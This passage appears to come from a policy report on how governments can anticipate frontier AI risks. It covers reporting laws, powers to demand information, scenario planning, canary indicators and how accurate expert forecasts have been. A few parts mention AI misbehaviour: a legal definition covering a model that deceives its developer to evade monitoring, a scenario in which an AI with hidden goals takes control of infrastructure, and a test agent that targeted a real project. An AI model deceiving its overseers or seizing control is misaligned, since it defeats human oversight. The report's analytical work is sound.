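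On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, quotes the company saying it did not believe this process "should become the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only" and complains that officials finished it in August without publishing it. The centre often criticises Trump, though it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The dates it gives do support the narrower conclusion that OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after seeing the action against Anthropic, its competitor.

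That pressure probably makes it easier for US officials to get early access. Foreign governments learned that the US government could cut off their access to a model overnight.

### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, rely less on developers' goodwill. Developers can also sign an EU code of practice to show how they will comply with the Act, and the code sets more precise deadlines than the Act does.

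| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Training uses more than 10^25 operations, or the developer learns that it will | European Commission | Two weeks |
| EU model report (code) | Release on the EU market | AI Office | Normally by release |
| EU incident report | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
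| California incident report | A "critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| California summary of internal risks | A large developer assesses catastrophic risk from its own use of a model | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |

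The first of these comes closest to giving a government advance notice of training plans. A company has to reserve computing power before a large training run, so it often knows early that it will cross the threshold. But the notice mainly shows the size of the run, which is only a rough guide to what the model will do.

Neither law sets a reporting deadline when a developer discovers a dangerous ability in a model it has not released. Finding that a model can break into operating systems, for example, does not count as an incident. California's definition includes a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The other kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a death or injury.

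California's summary of internal risks is more useful for horizon scanning because it covers models that nobody outside the company can use, but it can still arrive late. If Anthropic had sent one three months after its staff began using Mythos Preview, the state would have received it on 24 May, nearly seven weeks after the public announcement. The EU AI Act's coverage of internal use is also uncertain, because the Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

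### Powers to demand information

A government can also require developers to share information. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to set developers of these models a deadline for handing over documents. It can evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough or it needs to investigate a serious risk, for instance after a qualified alert from the EU's Scientific Panel. A company that refuses can be fined.

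During the wait for Mythos, a Commission spokesperson said that once these powers began, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". ENISA started testing soon after they began, but it had been negotiating access since May, so this is weak evidence that the powers worked. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, argues that the EU should not have to ask a private company's permission to examine a threat to its own infrastructure, and wants the AI Office to be able to test cyber abilities in-house. That will take staff, and The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36. Those staff also need some idea of what to ask for, which is hard when a model is still secret.

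The UK has no comparable power. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers to access models. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. According to the report, the UK also lacks independent checks on companies' safety claims, controls on how companies use models internally, mandatory incident reports and a power to halt deployment.

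The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory testing in early December. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his warning that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are in the US and China, outside UK jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, much as the EU applies its rules to foreign companies that sell there, but the UK is a smaller market and a company might leave. Such a condition would also not cover models that a US company uses only internally.

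Still, the UK came close to losing access in September even though it had passed no such law. A statutory power would be most useful against a company that was reluctant to share a model it wanted to sell in Britain, and of little use if the US government had told the company not to share it.

In October the government said it would look at ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses, as part of its work on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Such reports would help officials learn from failures, but would not show them a new model before release.

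### Disclosure to defenders, and whistleblowers

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes that anyone who finds evidence of a dual-use capability, such as a developer, should report it to a central coordinator. Dual-use capabilities are those that can serve both harmful and defensive purposes. The coordinator would pass important reports to defenders, meaning the agencies and companies able to analyse the problem and respond. Reporting could be voluntary, mandatory or a mixture, and the aim is to give everyone as much time as possible to respond.

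Under the 2024 proposal, Anthropic would have reported the cyber findings on Mythos Preview while the model was still in internal use, and the coordinator could have alerted CISA and the makers of the affected software together. The June order set up a narrower clearinghouse, run with industry, that finds software vulnerabilities and coordinates the patches. The proposal would also cover AI models' own capabilities, in biology as well as cyber security. A mandatory version of it would need a workable definition of a reportable capability, while a voluntary one would have the same weakness as AISI's arrangements.

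When a company stays silent, its employees may be the only other source of information. SB 53 protects certain staff who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or their own managers. In the UK, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs on 13 October that they had left over safety concerns. MPs then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee later listed weak protection for whistleblowers among its ten gaps.

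Whistleblowers can reveal what formal reports would leave out, such as a safety warning that managers ignored. But governments can't control when whistleblowers come forward. Most wait until they are worried enough to risk their careers, perhaps after they have left the company and their knowledge has started to go out of date. A single whistleblower may also have seen only part of the evidence.

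### The case for secrecy

Companies have good security reasons to withhold some of this information. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. A small group of unauthorised users gained access to the model that same day. Outside testing also carries risks. When AISI gave agents internet access, one of them targeted a real software project.

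These are mostly arguments against publishing information, and governments can receive it without publishing it. The June order requires protections for confidentiality, cyber security and intellectual property, and against untrustworthy insiders. ENISA and the Commission expect to have a secure testing platform ready by the end of 2026. Withholding information from defenders also creates security risks, since agencies such as CISA have to protect networks against similar models that may come from less careful developers.

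Trade secrets are easier to deal with in principle, because a horizon scanner needs to know what a model can do and how it has failed, but usually not how it was trained. Testers who want to be sure they have seen a model's full abilities may need more, including configurations and details of safeguards. A company has more reason to worry about its secrets if the government's advisers work for its competitors.

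A third worry is premature alarm, because an unfinished model may behave differently from the final one and an early result may be wrong. But reporting such results privately, with their uncertainty stated, does little harm if officials treat them as weak signals. Companies also announce alarming results when it suits them. Schneier, for example, called the Mythos launch a PR play.

The harder problem is how a government may respond to bad news from a developer. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. On 24 March, while Mythos Preview was in internal use, a federal court temporarily blocked that decision and called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Less than three months later, another department forced the company to withdraw its newest models. A developer that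 saw this may test less, write less down or report later.

Mandatory reporting would partly solve this, because honest companies would no longer face consequences that competitors avoid by staying silent. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, says voluntary reports have "proven insufficient" and calls for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how companies use models internally. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure and court review. Limits like those would let a company report an alarming result without having to guess whether it would lose the model.

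## Methods for turning evidence into a picture of the future

A company's test results describe a model that already exists, but officials also have to judge what the next few years may bring. Access to today's models is not enough for this, so officials combine evidence with expert opinion, using several methods that fail in different ways.

| Method | Inputs | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
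| Delphi survey | Anonymous expert answers over several rounds | A group judgement and its spread | Members drift towards the middle without new evidence |
| IDEA protocol | Private estimates before and after a discussion | A combined probability or range | The average hides a split |
| Scenarios | A few large uncertainties and expert opinion | Several contrasting futures | Readers treat them as predictions or ignore the unwelcome ones |
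| Warning indicators | A feared event and a map of what it depends on | A short list of things to watch | The event arrives by a route nobody mapped |
| Scientific assessment | Published research and expert review | An account of what experts know and dispute | The science moves on before publication |

### Delphi surveys and the IDEA protocol

Committees are a poor way to collect expert opinion, because junior members may defer to senior ones and a confident speaker can win without the best evidence. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid these problems. An organiser recruits a panel and sends its members the same questions, sometimes after a first round in which they suggest what to ask. Members answer anonymously, and the organiser sends back a summary, usually the median answer, the spread and the reasons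 given for unusual answers. Members then answer again, and can change their minds without embarrassment. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing, and the organiser then reports the result. The conservation scientists' annual scan is similar but includes a meeting.

Delphi panels can converge for bad reasons. If the organiser sends back only the median estimate, a panellist with an unusual but well-founded view may move towards it just because it is the median. A narrow final spread is therefore weak evidence that the panel is right. Delphi surveys can also take months, long enough for AI to improve noticeably.

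The IDEA protocol is a newer procedure named after its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order, because people who start with a best guess tend to set too narrow a range around it. The experts then see one another's anonymous answers and discuss them. A facilitator asks for evidence and clears up ambiguous wording, but does not push for agreement. Afterwards everyone makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these, often with a simple average. Some facilitators give more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers.

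Suppose five experts estimate the chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will complete a research project with no human direction. Their second-round answers are 5%, 10%, 10%, 60% and 70%. The mean is 31% and the median is 10%. A minister who received only the mean would think the panel saw a moderate risk, when three members consider the event unlikely and two think it will probably happen. The notes of the discussion are more useful here than the average, because they might show that the two groups understand "human direction" differently, or that the experts who gave high estimates have seen results that the others have not.

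*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) similarly criticises earlier surveys of AI experts for often asking ambiguous questions, defining expertise narrowly, and not training respondents in quantitative forecasting. A probability alone also cannot show why experts disagree or what would change their minds. IDEA's discussion step helps clarify the questions and bring out the experts' reasons, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody on the panel has.

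### How the UK built its first AI scenarios

When experts disagree this widely, planners can prepare for several outcomes instead of deciding who is right. The Government Office for Science developed its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) for this purpose in 2023. Its staff chose five factors that were important and highly uncertain: how capable AI would become, who would control and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate.

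For each of five factors, they described two plausible extremes for 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. The staff then checked each outcome against every other and threw out combinations whose outcomes were incompatible, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the staff wrote these up as full narratives.

Five factors form ten pairs, each with four combinations of extremes, so the consistency checks require 40 judgements. Rejecting one combination, such as very capable AI that few people use, removes eight of the 32 futures, because the other three factors can still go either way. One wrong judgement could therefore eliminate a quarter of the possibilities before the vote. Since the experts voted for variety, a scenario's place in the final five is not evidence that it is likely.

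The office consulted more than 70 experts, but it worked quickly to be ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and acknowledged that it might have missed evidence or perspectives. It also commissioned a small study of public reactions, in which participants put safety above capability and found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits.

The office left UK policy responses out of every scenario so that departments could use the scenarios to test new policies. It also avoided any future that was mostly favourable. Both choices make the scenarios better for testing plans but worse as forecasts, since the government will probably act before 2030.

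### What changed in June 2026

The Government Office for Science produced its new set of scenarios with AISI and the technology department. It kept the original uncertainties with some changes and rewrote the evidence behind them. After comments from peer reviewers, it separated job losses from adoption, because firms can use AI widely without replacing many workers. That made six uncertainties. Combining the two extremes of each would give 64 combinations, but the office seems to have revised its existing scenarios rather than starting again from these.

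It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty, where 1 and 5 mark the limits of what it considered plausible for 2030. Even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than in mid-2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
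| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The access score for Slow Burn is uncertain, because the office gives 3 in the narrative and 2 in an annex.

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because of limits on computing power, data and current model designs. Defences mostly keep up with attackers, and many organisations let AI do little without supervision. Progress slows after 2028 in Open Frontier too, but because conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones. Businesses and criminals both get cheap AI, countries depend less on the US, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

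In the two middle scenarios, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear, and allied countries agree on safety standards after some dangerous incidents. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market and firms replace staff on a large scale. Unemployment reaches recession levels, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and much of the profit leaves the UK.

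The Take-Off scenario begins in 2029, when automated AI research produces systems that outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A partnership between the US government and leading companies controls the best systems. The leading system picked up hidden goals during training, and by 2030 it controls critical infrastructure.

The most useful scenarios in the set are the pairs that assume the same AI capabilities but have different outcomes. Augmented Growth ends in a boom and Transformation Economy in a jobs crisis, so a department that followed only news about capabilities could not tell which was coming.

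The revision also dropped two useful combinations of scores. In 2023, one scenario scored 5 for capability but only 2 for use, and another scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety. The office lists as a limitation that very capable AI might coexist with low adoption. Losing the second combination is more serious, because the only scenario with superhuman AI is now one in which people have lost control of it. If a department's plan fails in Take-Off, its staff cannot easily tell whether the cause is the AI's capability or the loss of control.

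*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) describes a one-day workshop that the Canadian government's Privy Council Office held with a think tank in March 2025 for about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. Three of the workshop's five scenarios involved superintelligence. In the first, two or more actors each had a system they could control, and the danger was war. In the second, only one actor did, and the danger was tyranny. In the third, nobody could control the system, and the danger was extinction. These dangers call for different preparations.

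The 2026 scenarios may already be going out of date. In the slowest scenario, the office expected AI in 2030 to complete software tasks that would take an experienced person days. Recent models can reportedly already finish week-long tasks, at least some of the time, so the office's minimum for 2030 looks too low on this measure, although AI still has to become more reliable and spread through the economy.

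### Should the scenarios have probabilities?

The Government Office for Science treated the likelihood of each scenario as outside the scope of its work. It distinguished risk, where more data can improve an estimate, from deep uncertainty, where people may not know the range of possible outcomes.

There are also technical reasons to leave out probabilities. The scenarios overlap, and the real future could include parts of several or move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. Each scenario also assumes that the UK government does not intervene. A probability for Take-Off would have to mean either "if the UK does nothing" or "after whatever the UK does", and readers could easily confuse the two.

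*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues on practical grounds against ranking AI risks by likelihood. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or assessed as less likely than once in 100,000 years. Rules like these can exclude a new danger because nobody has enough evidence to score it.

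But people still make assumptions about likelihood when scenarios come without probabilities. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption and worked with Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That may well have been sensible, since those three put the most pressure on the health system. But the department set aside the two scenarios in which progress slows and gave no explicit estimate of how likely they were. If other departments made the opposite choice, the government would have no common basis for comparing their plans.

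The office makes some judgements about likelihood as well. In 2023 it rejected combinations as implausible, and its 2026 findings include several statements about what AI will "likely" do. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also call a complete stall in AI progress unlikely, without giving a numerical probability.

A department can often make a decision with only a rough probability. Suppose it could spend £10 million on a safeguard that would prevent £1 billion of damage, but only in a future like Take-Off. The spending would break even at a 1% chance of that future. Officials do not have to decide between 5% and 40%, because the safeguard is worthwhile at either figure. If credible estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, however, the department needs to know that its decision depends on which estimate is right.

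On balance, the office was right not to assign a probability to each whole scenario, but it should have asked experts for probabilities of specific events that would help tell the scenarios apart. For example, open-weight models lag about 18 months behind the frontier in the Transformation Economy scenario and come much closer in Open Frontier. Experts could forecast the gap at the end of 2028, and anyone could later check their answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) moved in this direction by using scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, together with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

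Mengesha and colleagues criticise *AI Scenarios 2030* for a different reason, that it describes possible worlds without working out what the government would need to be able to do in them. They propose listing many crises and rating each government capability against each crisis. In their pilot they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, mostly by their own judgement, so the rankings mean little so far. Every crisis they collected could occur in at least two of the UK's five scenarios, which suggests that some preparations would be useful even without agreement on which future is most likely.

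The office suggests three ways to use its scenarios. Officials can choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there, which is called backcasting. They can test an existing policy against all five scenarios to see where it fails, or they can add a shock, such as a safety check that stops working. The office also tells policy teams to ask how they would know which future was approaching and what they would need to measure. It leaves the answers to the teams, who need warning indicators to find them.

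### Artificial canaries

Cremer and Whittlestone use "canaries" to mean advances in AI that would give early warning of something larger, after the birds that coal miners once took underground to detect bad air early. Their three-step method starts from an event that somebody already wants to anticipate.

Organisers first ask experts which milestones lie on the way to the event. They should ask each expert about their own field. A machine learning researcher may have no special insight into when AI will match humans, but can describe the problems they see every day with current methods. A psychologist can say which human abilities machines seem to lack. The organisers then turn these shortcomings into milestones. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest starting with interviews and then surveying a larger group to see which milestones many experts accept.

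The experts next draw a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first makes progress on the second possible. They can draw separate maps and merge them, or debate a single map and vote where they cannot agree. Finally, they look for the canaries, which are milestones with many outgoing arrows and bottlenecks that everything else has to pass through.

A small, invented map for autonomous AI research might look like this:

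| Milestone | What it needs first | What it directly unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing and fixing its own mistakes | Nothing on this map | Unattended experiments; judging results; managing other agents |
| Running a week-long experiment unattended | Fixing mistakes | A full project |
| Managing a team of AI agents | Fixing mistakes | A full project |
| Judging whether a result is sound | Fixing mistakes | Choosing the next question |
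| Choosing the next question to study | Judging results | A full project |

Fixing mistakes is the canary because it has three outgoing arrows, while every other milestone has one. But it is still too vague to monitor. Officials could turn it into an indicator by having testers plant an error halfway through a long programming task and setting a threshold in advance, such as a model finding and repairing the error in 80% of runs. They would also need to name someone to run the test every few months.

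A single objection can change the map. Suppose an expert points out that several agents could check one another's work, so none of them has to be good at catching its own mistakes. The arrows from fixing mistakes to unattended experiments and to managing other agents would disappear, leaving it with only one arrow, and the government might have spent a year watching the wrong thing. Judging results would still be a bottleneck, because it is the only route on the map to choosing the next question.

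Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on AI that performs as well as an average adult at economically important tasks. They took the milestones from interviews with 25 experts in fields such as computer science and neuroscience, but drew the arrows themselves, so the result is only an illustration. It pointed to three canaries: the ability to break information into separate, reusable concepts; the ability to reason about things not directly visible, such as someone's intentions; and flexible memory, which they expected to help AI keep learning as new information arrived.

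Flexible memory may still be a useful early warning sign, because the UK's 2026 scenarios also differ on continual learning. In the two slow scenarios, AI is poor at keeping skills it learns after release, while in Take-Off it learns continuously. An official who wanted early evidence of Take-Off could reasonably test for continual learning.

The method assumes that abilities arrive in some order, with time between them. Cremer and Whittlestone base this partly on how abilities develop in children and animals, and recommend including experts on both. But AI's jagged abilities have not followed the human order very closely. Several abilities can also improve together when a developer trains a better general model. A sudden jump, like the one on AISI's Zero Energy range, leaves very little time between the warning and the event. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that some canaries may come too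 late, and suggest adding estimates of timing to the maps.

They also warn that a good map of what AI research still needs could help developers make faster progress. A government could reduce this risk by keeping detailed maps private, but that would conflict with their aim of using canaries to start public debate before a technology arrives. They think it is better to spend a little too much on monitoring because of false alarms than to miss a major change, so they favour a low threshold for calling something a canary. A low threshold makes sense if a canary prompts closer study, but not if it automatically triggers a burdensome restriction.

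### Looking beyond scaling

Most maps and scenarios start from the methods that AI developers use now. Much recent progress has come from scaling, which means training models with more computing power and data, but that may change.

The security centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, studied this possibility. *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) reports that the centre's study, published in April, examined 15 alternative approaches, including new model designs, other training methods and new kinds of hardware. The researchers considered how each might address current weaknesses in performance, reliability, adaptability and originality.

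They concluded that future gains would probably come from combining approaches rather than from a single breakthrough. They expected the most from further training after the initial run, the use of tools and the design of whole systems. Access to large amounts of computing power would still separate leading countries from the rest, so data centres are still worth following.

It warns that a promising new method may look worse at first because developers have spent years tuning today's methods. Its early benchmark scores could lead officials to dismiss it just when a warning would be most useful. Automated AI research would make scanning harder still, because AI could pursue many more lines of research at once. The Government Office for Science says of Slow Burn that a slowdown could push developers towards new designs, which might then surprise institutions that had got used to slow progress.

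The Turing researchers called for a standing assessment function for national security, with staff from several disciplines who would monitor new approaches continuously. They also wanted more secure ways for the government to exchange information with frontier developers and other trusted partners. A permanent team has a clear advantage over a one-off study because a list of 15 approaches will need regular updating. The team could also record what it dismissed and why, and check later whether it was right. But it would need people who understood unfashionable methods as well as the dominant one, and its managers would have to tolerate years of watching approaches that came to nothing.

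### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Scenarios and canaries both need a reliable account of what AI can do now. Governments can get one from a scientific assessment, in which experts review the published research and set out what it supports. One example is the International AI Safety Report, which the UK government commissioned after the 2023 summit. AISI helps run the report's secretariat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and has ultimate responsibility for its content.

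More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, with a leader for each chapter and two lead writers for the whole report. Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. The writers then sent the combined draft for review to senior researchers, civil society organisations, an advisory panel that includes national nominees, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers had to consider the comments but decided which to accept, and no government or company could veto a finding. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for people with different politics to accept the evidence.

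From the start of the project, writers have had rules for handling disagreement. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), they should acknowledge where and why experts disagree and present the debate objectively. They should work towards consensus, and can note dissenting views if differences remain. This avoids the main danger of an averaged estimate, because readers can see that there is a dispute and what it concerns. For example, the 2026 edition considers a slowdown, steady improvement and dramatic acceleration all plausible for progress to 2030, and gives reasons for each. Officials who have to choose which to plan for first may find that frustrating, and the added forecasts are meant to help.

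Keeping the report current has been harder. When the first edition came out in January 2025, models that reason at length before answering were new, and it was unclear how much they would matter. By October they were ordinary tools, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were publishing an extra "Key Update". The best score on a set of very difficult expert-written questions had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year. A second update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November (Australian Department of Industry, *Second key update*, 2025), and the second full edition came out in February 2026.

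Policymakers received three publications in the five months from October to February, after none in the previous eight months. Short updates on a single subject are a sensible compromise because writers can finish them quickly and experts can still check them. Some delay remains, because the updates assess published research and cannot cover findings before they are published.

The impression that even a careful assessment gives depends on which figure it emphasizes. The 2026 edition reports that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The Government Office for Science's figure for the same month is 12 hours, probably in large part because it counts tasks that AI completes only about half the time. An official deciding whether to let AI work unsupervised needs the half-hour figure, but the 12-hour figure is more useful for horizon scanning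 because attackers can try again after a failure and unreliable abilities often become reliable later.

Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the second edition to emerging risks from the most capable AI. They now leave issues such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered, to other assessments, including the work of a new United Nations scientific panel. The narrower scope makes frequent updates more practical, but a government that relied on this source alone would learn little about harms that do not depend on frontier capabilities.

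## How well experts have predicted AI progress

Delphi surveys, scenarios and canary maps all depend on experts' judgement about where AI is heading. Forecasting in general has a decent record. In an analysis of about one million settled questions, crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though with systematic bias in some important areas (reported in EconoTimes, *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, 2026). AI forecasts are harder to grade. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in their RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, say too few have reached their dates to check whether forecasters are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

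In AI forecasts whose dates have passed, most experts underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would rise. Their record on predicting what AI would do outside tests is mixed.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, mainly in geopolitics. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another to change their answers. By September 2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes, and the institute graded them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

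Four of those questions concerned AI tests. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
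| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. One result that had been given a 9% chance would be weak evidence of a mistake, but progress beat expectations in all four cases. These results were not independent, since a general speed-up in AI would raise every score, so they are best read as evidence of one large mistake about the pace of AI progress.

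Across all 38 questions, the gap between the groups nearly vanished. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms. One predicted no change, and the other extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend line. A scanning team could sensibly start from the trend and ask any expert who departs from it to explain why.

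The domain experts may have done better than the superforecasters on AI partly by luck. In climate technology, the experts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups of experts seem to have expected fast progress in their own field, and AI did progress quickly.

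The institute also found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. A good record of predicting benchmark results is therefore little reason to trust someone's estimate of that risk.

### Biology: too slow, then too fast

In July 2025 the institute published a study of AI and biological risk, summarised in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, gained particular abilities.

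The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched a top team by April 2025. The experts' own estimates therefore implied, before the study was published, that the risk was about five times their headline figure.

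The experts' advice on safeguards is more reliable because it depends less on timing. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

A later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, found the opposite error. In it, 77 people predicted the result of a randomised trial. Active Site, a non-profit, had given 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

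| Median forecast of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups of novices were about the same size, five people succeeded without AI and four with it. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but they suggest that the median forecast of 27% was far too high. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate even for novices without AI, perhaps because people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard it is to learn. There were only 17 virologists, so this is weak evidence about virologists in general.

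The two studies are consistent because they measured different things. The o3 model answered written questions about experiments, while the novices had to keep cells alive and get their procedures to work. AISI's earlier finding, that a frontier model made non-experts much more likely to write a feasible protocol, also concerned a written task. Experts expected AI to take longer than it did to do well on the written questions, and they expected it to help novices in the lab more than it did.

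Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

### The latest results

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In one question, respondents predicted the longest METR time horizon at an 80% success rate that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted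 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In under three weeks, the record had nearly reached the level the experts had forecast for December.

A trend line would have been more accurate here too. To get from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year, the record would have had to double about every 216 days. That is slower than METR's long-run trend of 196.5 days, and much slower than its trend of about 130 days for models since 2023. METR calculated both trends at a 50% success rate. If progress at 80% had kept the faster pace, the record would have reached about 6 hours by December.

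*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review by a LEAP panellist, reports similar errors in other forecasts. Todd forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Most of the panel expected a lower score. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

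Some of the later rise in FrontierMath scores may be due to corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says an update that June dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The 40% score came before the update, so the corrections cannot explain it.

Experts' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, about the equations of fluid flow. LEAP's experts did somewhat better. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve one by 2040.

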